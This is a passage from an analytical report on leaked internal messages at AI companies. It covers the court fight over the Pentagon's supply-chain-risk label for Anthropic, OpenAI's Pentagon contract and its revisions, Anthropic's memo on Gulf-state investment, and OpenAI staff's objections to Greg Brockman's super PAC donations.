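These are weak grounds for expecting sabotage, and Michael had relied more on Anthropic's public conduct. He wrote that the company "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Lin concluded that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, even if officials trust it less as a result.

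The memo would have been awkward evidence for the government, even in a case about trust. It showed that Amodei was angry with the Pentagon, but not that he would tamper with its software. If he had hinted at tampering, the government's lawyers would surely have made that the centre of their case. And the more they relied on his criticism, the more they would have supported Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for criticism.

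### Private talks and public criticism

That claim rested on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

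Lin's reasoning on motive depends on a contrast between the two sides' private and public behavior. The emails between Amodei and Michael stayed respectful for three months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years, during which the government gave the company high security clearances and praised its work. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the press. Hegseth then made his threat, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly refused.

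Lin also relied on the officials' language. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Since the private talks had been polite, she read this as a complaint about public pressure. She thought announcing the punishment on social media, before the Pentagon had done the required paperwork, made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

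The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have protected the company, which made it hard to argue that the refusal alone explained the risk the government saw.

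Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence against Lin's reading, because he demanded a change to the contract and did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism also came so close together that the timing cannot show which one the Pentagon was responding to. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence for Lin's view, because he wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic became hostile in the press.

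Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its own employees and contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this more lenient standard did not apply, because the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors went well beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under that standard. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

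### The appeals court's opposite answer

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252, but held that the 2018 law covered more. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, a supplier can be a risk under that law if it may "manipulate" a product to deny some of its functions, even with good intentions.

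This reading made the argument over a hidden off switch much less important. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. Katsas had raised a similar point at the hearing on 19 May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he suggested setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and worries about a real-time off switch, and asked whether that still left the Pentagon with a concern about an unpredictable model.

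The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for that advocacy. The same judges had leaned toward this view in April, when their order called a refusal by Anthropic the "impetus" for the determination. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order.

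The D.C. Circuit and Lin may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own systems, and a refused contract term is a fairly natural reason for that. Lin also had to consider orders that forbade every federal agency to use Claude and told military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, for which a refused term is a much weaker reason. But this difference cannot explain the whole conflict, because both courts had Michael's memorandum before them and drew opposite conclusions from it about the Pentagon's motive.

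Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She thought "manipulate" in the law's list of risks must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because the list also includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

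Bot Mutiny's account of the majority opinion and the dissent does not mention Amodei's memo. The account may have left out a passing reference, but the reasons it gives for both positions do not depend on the memo. The majority held that the refusal of a contract term was enough to justify the exclusion, so what Amodei wrote to his staff afterwards hardly matters. Henderson's argument was about the meaning of a statute, which the memo does not affect.

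### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quoted the company's warning that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had called any such error harmless because Anthropic later responded and did not change his mind. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* described the company's broader argument that the decision exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

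On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few requests for a full-court rehearing. Until the court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands even though Lin has set aside the designation under section 3252.

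### Whether the government may punish a leaked memo

Neither court decided whether the government may retaliate against a company for an internal message that leaks. Lin did not need to, because the memo came out too late to have motivated the designation. The D.C. Circuit's majority did not need to either, because it found that Anthropic's speech was not the cause.

Lin's order offers some support for protecting a Slack post written for employees. She treated what Anthropic told the Pentagon in private as protected speech, along with its public statements, so a statement need not be public to be protected. But those private statements were arguments addressed to the government. In applying the more lenient test for contractors, she also gave weight to Anthropic's attempts to reach the general public, and a post for employees is not such an attempt.

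An older Supreme Court case, *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), is closer to the facts of a leak. After hearing about the attempt on President Reagan's life, a clerical worker in a Texas constable's office told a colleague that she hoped the next one would succeed. Another employee overheard her and told the constable, who fired her. The Court ruled for her, five to four. If the First Amendment can protect a private remark like that from a government employee, it would be odd for a contractor's criticism of military policy to lose protection because someone passed it to a reporter. Still, a chief executive has far more power over a company than a clerk has over a constable's office, and the government could argue that his words are better evidence of the risk of relying on the company.

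That argument would sometimes be right. If an executive told staff to weaken a model that the military depended on, the Pentagon could reasonably act on the leaked memo as evidence of a plan. Acting on a memo that contains only criticism is much harder to defend, but the government has not accepted even that limit. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

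Timing kept Amodei's memo out of the dispute over the March determination, but a new determination could cite it from the start. Michael had cited the memo in court eleven weeks before Hegseth refused, on 3 June, to reconsider the exclusion. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon would have little reason to cite the memo, since it could rely on the refused contract term. In Lin's court, citing it could even hurt the government by giving Anthropic written proof that officials had held the company's criticism against it.

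## OpenAI's messages to staff about its own Pentagon deal

Sam Altman addressed OpenAI's staff about a Pentagon deal at least four times between 26 February and 3 March 2026. Three of these messages leaked, and Altman published the other himself on the day he sent it. In it, he admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and announced that it would change the contract.

### What Altman told staff, and how it came out

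Altman sent the first message, a memo, on the evening of Thursday 26 February, about a day before Anthropic's deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported it first, and Axios then obtained the text. Altman wrote that the dispute was now "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. He also told staff that he was looking for a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks, and that there had been meetings about it in the previous couple of days. Many people seem to have missed that he told staff about the talks. Gold, in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, wrote that "it turned out" Altman had been negotiating, as if this had emerged only afterwards.

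Altman's memo made the talks sound less advanced than they were. He wrote that OpenAI would "see if there is a deal". But according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, he had called Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, the day before, and within a day the two had a rough framework that accepted "all lawful purposes".

The memo also gave reason to think the limits might be weak. Altman said he would ask for a contract covering any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of excluded uses. But some surveillance of Americans is lawful and could run in the cloud, so neither exception would cover it.

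Altman spoke to the whole staff on Friday afternoon, just after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the meeting from a written summary and an attendee's account. Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its users, and would not force the company to override a model's refusal. He said it was also willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. One of OpenAI's national security officials told staff that Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had broken down partly because Amodei had published blog posts that upset the department. Altman announced the deal on X that night.

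On Monday 2 March, Sam Altman conceded mistakes in a message on OpenAI's internal system, then shared it on X later that day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He labelled the public version a "re-post of an internal post". He wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal on Friday, and that although he had been trying to calm the dispute, "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) was online by 10 p.m. in Washington.

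The fourth message came at another staff meeting, on Tuesday 3 March, and several outlets soon had accounts of it. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to a person quoted in *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. OpenAI declined to comment.

### The contract before and after

OpenAI published part of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added the new clauses to the same page two days later.

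| Subject | Text published 28 February | Change announced 2 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with listed laws | No intentional use for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Data bought from commercial sellers | No mention | The Pentagon "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking with such data |
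| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | No exclusion; intelligence work must follow listed laws and directives | OpenAI says the Pentagon has agreed they will not use its services, but quotes no clause |
| Autonomous weapons | Models may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | None |

The most important change was about commercial data. The first text restricted only "private information", which, as Axios pointed out, would have left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. OpenAI's staff had struggled to explain this. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said in a public question session on X that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). She claimed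 that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse such data in bulk. But Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant.

The new wording is clearly better than the old, but "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for incidental collection, in which US agencies sweep up data about Americans while gathering it on foreigners. The word "surveillance" may be a problem too. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that he doubted the Pentagon would apply it to compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds.)

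The deal's terms on weapons did not change. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that the company's promise not to "direct" autonomous weapons would still let its models form part of one, as long as they did not make the final decision. OpenAI's main answer was that its models would run only in the cloud, while an autonomous weapon needs a model on board. Anthropic had considered the same arrangement in its own talks and rejected it, because drones can connect to distant data centres. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, defends OpenAI's position by arguing that the main attraction of autonomous drones is that they keep working when an enemy jams their communications. That is a good reason to expect the Pentagon to want other models for such drones, but the cloud restriction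 is still not a ban on using OpenAI's models in autonomous weapons.

### What staff and users objected to

OpenAI's employees had several complaints. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, thought the company had accepted "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to make the deal look more restrictive. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* reached much the same view of the published text. The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". An employee who spoke to Gold anonymously was unhappy with how OpenAI had rushed such an important contract and how its leaders had communicated it. The same employee said that many colleagues accepted that OpenAI should support the government, and that some were annoyed that people were treating Anthropic as heroic after its years of little-noticed work with the Pentagon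 and Palantir.

After the amendment, Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, said she wanted independent lawyers to analyse the new language. Noam Brown, a prominent researcher there, backed the revised terms. But he wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, as The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reported.

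Outside the company, much of the anger was about timing. In Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026), Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, said that AI companies could have stood together but had let the administration play them off against one another. Users started a campaign to leave ChatGPT for Claude. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that show uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rising 295% in a day. Few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to how many users left.

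### Why OpenAI changed the contract

The Decoder wrote that the reversal "likely comes down to a string of leaks over the weekend". Those leaks were mostly about Altman's calls to Michael while Anthropic was still negotiating. They help explain why Altman conceded that the deal looked opportunistic, but they don't explain the new clauses well, because those clauses deal with surveillance and not with the charge that he undercut a rival.

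Leaked messages to staff probably mattered even less. Thursday's memo gave critics a standard for judging the deal, but they would have had one anyway, because Altman also supported the red lines publicly before he announced the deal (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). Amodei's memo attacking the deal's safeguards came out two days after the amendment.

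Public criticism of the published contract explains the change much better. OpenAI released its excerpt on Saturday, and critics quickly noticed that it didn't deal with commercial data. They knew to look for this because The Atlantic had reported that Anthropic's talks broke down over bulk data on Americans. By Monday night OpenAI had a clause on that subject. Altman gave a similar explanation, writing that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear. OpenAI's release of the excerpt therefore probably did more to change the contract than any other disclosure, since nobody could have found the gap without the text.

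The public's influence is hard to separate from the staff's, because employees were making the same criticisms on the same website. Staff pressure probably explains much of the speed. Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were aimed at calming employees, many of whom had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Altman also announced the amendment to staff first. It is harder for a company to replace researchers who quit over a contract than users who delete an app.

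None of this pressure would have worked if the Pentagon had refused to change the deal. It had just banned Anthropic, whose model was the first used in its most sensitive systems, and it needed a replacement. It may also have thought it was conceding very little. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Critics had also objected to the weapons clause, but it did not change, which suggests that OpenAI changed what it could change easily. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI asked for stronger limits on weapons.

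### What Altman gained by publishing the message

Altman gave up little secrecy by posting Monday's message on X, because it would almost certainly have leaked anyway. His two previous messages to staff had reached reporters within about a day. A reporter working from a leak might have led with "opportunistic and sloppy" and put the contract language further down. Publishing the whole text ensured that readers got his admission together with the contract language meant to fix the problem.

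Calling it an internal post also helped Altman. Readers tend to believe what an executive tells staff, and reporters repeated the label. Nolan, for example, described the text as "an internal memo shared on social media". The label was probably accurate, because thousands of employees could compare the two versions and Altman would have been foolish to alter one. But this shows only that he told staff and the public the same thing, not that he wrote the message with only staff in mind.

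Parts of Altman's message read as though he wrote them for a wider audience. PC Gamer's *'We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday'* (2026) quoted a passage in which he says that "a lot of people have asked" and that he would rather go to jail than follow an unconstitutional order. His admission was also careful. He regretted the haste and poor communication, and presented the new clauses as a way to make OpenAI's principles "very clear". He did not say that the first contract had failed to protect Americans from surveillance with purchased data, which was the most important criticism.

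Altman's published message left out some of what he told staff at the leaked meeting the next day. In the message, he wrote that the government should make "the key decisions about society" and that OpenAI wanted a seat at the table. At the meeting, he bluntly told staff that they had no say over operations and that Hegseth had the final authority. He also made the commercial argument that good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and suggested that Elon Musk's company xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want", according to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*.

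This comparison is a little unfair, since people speak more loosely when answering questions than when writing. Altman had also said publicly on Saturday that OpenAI did not want to judge particular lawful military actions, so the leak mainly revealed how he defended that position to colleagues. That is still useful to know, because many employees would find the argument about xAI persuasive, and a chief executive trying to stay on good terms with the Pentagon would be unlikely to publish it.

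If executives come to expect to publish every important message, they will presumably write them all this way and save their franker reasoning for meetings. Staff would then have less in writing to hold executives to.

### Why critics still discounted it

Publishing a message proves what the company told its staff, but OpenAI's critics wanted to know what the contract said. OpenAI had released only excerpts, and said that government rules prevented it from publishing the rest because the contract covered a classified system. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you," as The Intercept reported. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

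The missing text matters because one clause of a contract can weaken another. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the amendment a significant improvement on surveillance, but he had already warned that nobody could tell how firm OpenAI's limits were without seeing the whole contract. Carson said he did not believe that the exclusion of intelligence agencies was in the contract. OpenAI's descriptions of that exclusion also differed slightly. Altman wrote that serving these agencies would require a "follow-on modification" to the contract, while OpenAI later said it would require "a new agreement", which sounds like a stricter requirement. Barak said that OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any such change publicly.

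Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, thought only releasing the contract would settle the matter. As a compromise, some analysts and OpenAI employees proposed that independent lawyers read the full contract and report to concerned staff. This would protect any classified details and still give employees better evidence than Altman's word. On 4 March, two days after Altman's message, OpenAI's Connie LaRossa said the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder.

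A company can also revise a promise it has published. In February OpenAI listed "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. By August it was citing a longer set of national security principles, which rule out systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". OpenAI explains there that this does not require a human decision on every action the system takes. The new rule is more precise than the old one, but in places looser. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) also promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies. This could help officials check how agencies use AI, but the findings from its review tools would stay within government.

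Outsiders eventually obtained some documents that OpenAI had not chosen to release. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) used records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the Pentagon had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). That contract was apparently the earlier one that the February deal expanded, so the request does not disprove what Altman told staff about the government respecting a model's refusals. But it suggests that the Pentagon cared a good deal about how often the models would refuse, which is a reason to want to see the clause.

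## Anthropic's memo on taking investment from Gulf states

In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and he set limits on what it would give in return. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quoted the memo at length. It is easier to check than Altman's later messages about the Pentagon contract, because readers can compare it with what Anthropic did when it raised money in three subsequent private funding rounds and a stock market listing.

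Anthropic's rivals had turned to the Gulf first. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project backed by MGX, an Emirati state-owned investment firm, and four months later it announced plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. When Trump toured the region that May, Musk, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined him to meet Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but Anthropic's leaders were absent.

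### Amodei's argument to staff

Amodei's main reason was the amount of money on offer, which he put at "easily $100B or more". He wrote that staying at the frontier of AI would be "substantially harder" without it. He acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside", but he thought it very hard to run a company on the rule that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

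His case depended on the difference between taking Gulf states' money and giving them control of the technology. Anthropic had opposed large data centres in the Middle East, and sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He thought a shareholder without such control was much less dangerous, so he proposed a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment".

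Amodei saw a weakness in this plan. Even without a contractual say, an investor who might contribute to the next round has some "soft power" over a company that needs the money. He worried that the largest sums might be unavailable unless Anthropic agreed to things it opposed. He proposed to find out how much it could raise without agreeing to them, probably still many billions, and "then hold firm if they ask". This safeguard depends on the resolve of the same executives the investor would be pressuring.

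Under the heading "Erosion of Standards", Amodei blamed competition. Anthropic had pushed for a ban on big data centres in the Middle East because, without one, each company would have an incentive to get closer to the region's rulers than its rivals. That failed, and he believed most rivals were now comfortable with doing their largest training runs in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. He wrote that Anthropic needed to make up some of the resulting disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable". He had no such doubts about selling Claude in the region, as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage rules.

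In a section called "Comms Headaches", Amodei predicted that the press and social media users would accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, and called them "very stupid". He argued that it is consistent for a company to support a ban on something and then, if the ban fails, reluctantly do what everyone else is doing. In the extracts, he did not propose a public explanation to answer the criticism.

The general point about consistency is sound. A factory owner can lobby for a pollution law and still match competitors' costs until it passes. But the point fits this decision badly. Anthropic had wanted to ban data centres in the Gulf, and it was still refusing to build them. On investment, it had been following its own rule, and nothing in the extracts suggests that it had asked the government to ban Gulf investment.

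### What Anthropic had said and done before

According to The American Bazaar, CNBC had earlier reported that Anthropic refused money from Saudi Arabia because of national security concerns. Amodei's distinction between finance and the AI supply chain cannot explain that refusal, because Anthropic was turning down finance.

Accounts differ on how far Anthropic's earlier refusal of Gulf money went. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had ruled out all money from the region on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth only as a source the company had "previously ignored". The refusal of Saudi money may still stand. WIRED noted that Anthropic had not said whether its position on Saudi Arabia had changed, and the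 company named no Saudi fund among the investors in its two private rounds of 2026.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei had called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and argued that democracies must therefore set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* discussed the memo alongside that passage. Taken literally, the two are compatible, since the essay is about who controls the technology and a small shareholder does not control it. Still, few readers of the essay would have expected Amodei to seek investment from hereditary rulers the following summer.

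Anthropic's response to the leak was consistent with the memo but left out most of it. Christopher Nulty, a spokesperson, told WIRED that the supply chain for frontier AI should be on American soil, and that Anthropic served the Middle East commercially in line with its usage policy. Amodei had told staff the same. But the statement WIRED quoted did not mention investment, which was the subject of the story, or the risk of soft power.

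### The Gulf money that followed

Qatar invested first. In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, as a significant investor in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) did not give a figure for QIA's share.

The next round, in February 2026, raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic (2026) listed QIA again and named MGX as a co-leader. Two days before the announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide hundreds of millions of dollars. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) listed MGX but not QIA among the significant investors, although Zawya reported that QIA also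 took part.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company sold about $93.5 billion of stock at $83 a share in a public offering. MGX added to its stake in the offering. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that an MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on its whole stake at about $20 billion by the end of the first day. The Chinese news site 界面 reports in *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) that the stake made MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders.

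MGX could not have made most of that gain on the sum Bloomberg reported in February. To earn $20 billion on less than $1 billion, it would have needed the shares to rise more than twentyfold in nine months, which would value Anthropic at about $8 trillion. So MGX either invested far more than the reported sum or already owned shares bought at a much lower price. Varghese writes that MGX held a stake before February, and UAE Perspectives traces its investment to one made in 2024 by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that co-founded MGX. But EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before the February round.

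Some of the confusion may come from the sale of Anthropic shares owned by FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The Emirati property developer Hussain Sajwani bought $50 million of them in 2024, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The money from such a sale goes to the seller, so Gulf investors could own part of Anthropic before the company had taken any Gulf money. The memo may therefore have affected whom Anthropic would ask for funds more than who owned its shares.

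Amodei's promise of "purely financial" investment is harder to verify than the names of the funds, because Anthropic's announcements of the two 2026 rounds give no terms for individual investors. There is some indirect evidence that Anthropic kept its limit on data centres. The computing deals it listed in May were with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and SpaceX, and it mentioned no site in the Gulf.

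Soft power would be much harder to detect. In a policy paper that same month, Anthropic argued that the US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and condemned China's use of AI for censorship and repression. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticized the paper for not mentioning the company's Emirati part-owner. An investor's soft power might well lead to such an omission, but an American company writing about its government's main rival might have left out the Emirates anyway.

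### What the leak changed

The leak did not change the decision. Amodei had told staff that the company's leaders believed it was "the right one overall", and QIA invested within two months.

Nothing suggests that the leak affected the price Gulf funds paid for shares, but an effect can't be ruled out. The funds learned from WIRED that Anthropic badly wanted their money, which weakened its bargaining position. They also learned that Amodei had told his whole staff he would refuse requests for things like data centres. That probably strengthened Anthropic's position, since employees and the press would notice if he gave in. Anthropic announced a single valuation for each round, and it rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026. With so many other investors wanting shares, the Gulf funds had little leverage to demand a discount. They could have negotiated over side terms, which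 are not public.

The leak might also have delayed some of the money. Amodei had named the Emirates as a target, but MGX was not on the September list, and Abu Dhabi's rulers may have disliked the word "dictators". MGX has taken part in every round since, so any objection did not last.

The leak changed how people received the investment. Without it, QIA would have been one name in a long list of funds. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* presented the memo as a sign that even companies with an ethical reputation were abandoning their goals to pay for infrastructure. The Intercept was still quoting the memo eleven months later. Anthropic declined to comment for that article, so the company's only defence came from the same memo that gave critics their best quotations.

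### Whether Anthropic's principles gave way

The memo can be read as a frank account of a difficult choice. Amodei gave employees the main arguments against his decision, including one about soft power that an outsider might easily have missed. An executive who wanted to make the deal sound harmless would not have written about enriching dictators. He also told staff which concessions he would refuse, which gave them a way to judge him later.

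Critics read the memo as proof that Anthropic will set aside its principles for enough money. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Emirati stake made the company's case against authoritarianism look like "a cynical policy position". Tokson broadly agrees with Anthropic, however, about restricting chip exports to China.

This criticism is more serious because MGX's chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser. In a 2020 investigation, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, placed him at the centre of numerous hacking and surveillance operations. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company he also chairs, declined to comment to The Intercept, and neither G42 nor MGX responded to requests to interview him. Anthropic condemns China for similar uses of technology. The Intercept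 also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up access to Claude for their staff. Amodei had said he wanted customers in the region, provided Anthropic enforced its usage rules, but outsiders cannot see how strictly it does so.

The evidence supports part of each reading. Anthropic gave up a principle about whose money it would take, and Amodei came close to saying so, but it has apparently kept its principle about who should host the technology. Tokson's charge of cynicism goes further than the memo supports, since a company that cared only about money would not have planned to forgo the largest investments. However, that restraint was only a plan, and it is not publicly known whether any Gulf investor has asked for more than shares.

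Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed the money looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Even $1 billion from MGX would have been about 3% of the February round, and dozens of other investors took part. He could not have known that investor demand would be so strong. But if $20 billion for a fund owned by the Emirati state counts as enriching dictators, the harm he admitted to has turned out to be large. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so it would probably have made a lot of money from AI whatever Anthropic did.

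The better criticism is that Anthropic didn't explain its decision to the public. When QIA invested, Anthropic could have published most of Amodei's reasoning, without the insults. Its announcement that September simply listed the fund between a Canadian teachers' pension plan and the private equity firm TPG.

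## OpenAI's internal messages about the Leading the Future super PAC

In June 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told colleagues on Slack that he had no plans to give more money to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs politicians friendly to the AI industry. The group had said that he and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, and they had given half. He never announced the decision publicly. The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September. Two days later Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which uses internal Slack messages to describe the dispute behind the decision.

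OpenAI staff objected to how Brockman spent his own money. OpenAI said this spending had nothing to do with the company, but even people who worked there found it hard to separate the two.

### Leading the Future's backers and aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its main backers. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described it as a $100 million push against tougher AI laws and the legislators behind them. Political operatives Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto run the group, which has several affiliated super PACs and a nonprofit called Build American AI. The super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the nonprofit does not have to disclose its own.

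FEC records show that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. The main super PAC had taken in $75.8 million by the end of June 2026, so about a third of its money came from the Brockmans. (The donation Amodei brought up in his Pentagon memo was a separate one, to the super PAC MAGA Inc.)

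Leading the Future's campaigns have been more hostile to regulation than its stated position suggests. The group says it supports federal AI rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). In 2025, it and Build American AI spent $10 million calling for a federal law that would override state AI laws. It has also campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation or a halt to building data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

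Leading the Future's method comes from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026) explained in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a group amasses a huge fund and spends it to punish candidates who oppose its preferred rules and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law with safety and reporting requirements for the largest AI developers. Bores narrowly lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, after the group spent about $8.2 million against him and groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him.

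### What staff asked, and how OpenAI answered

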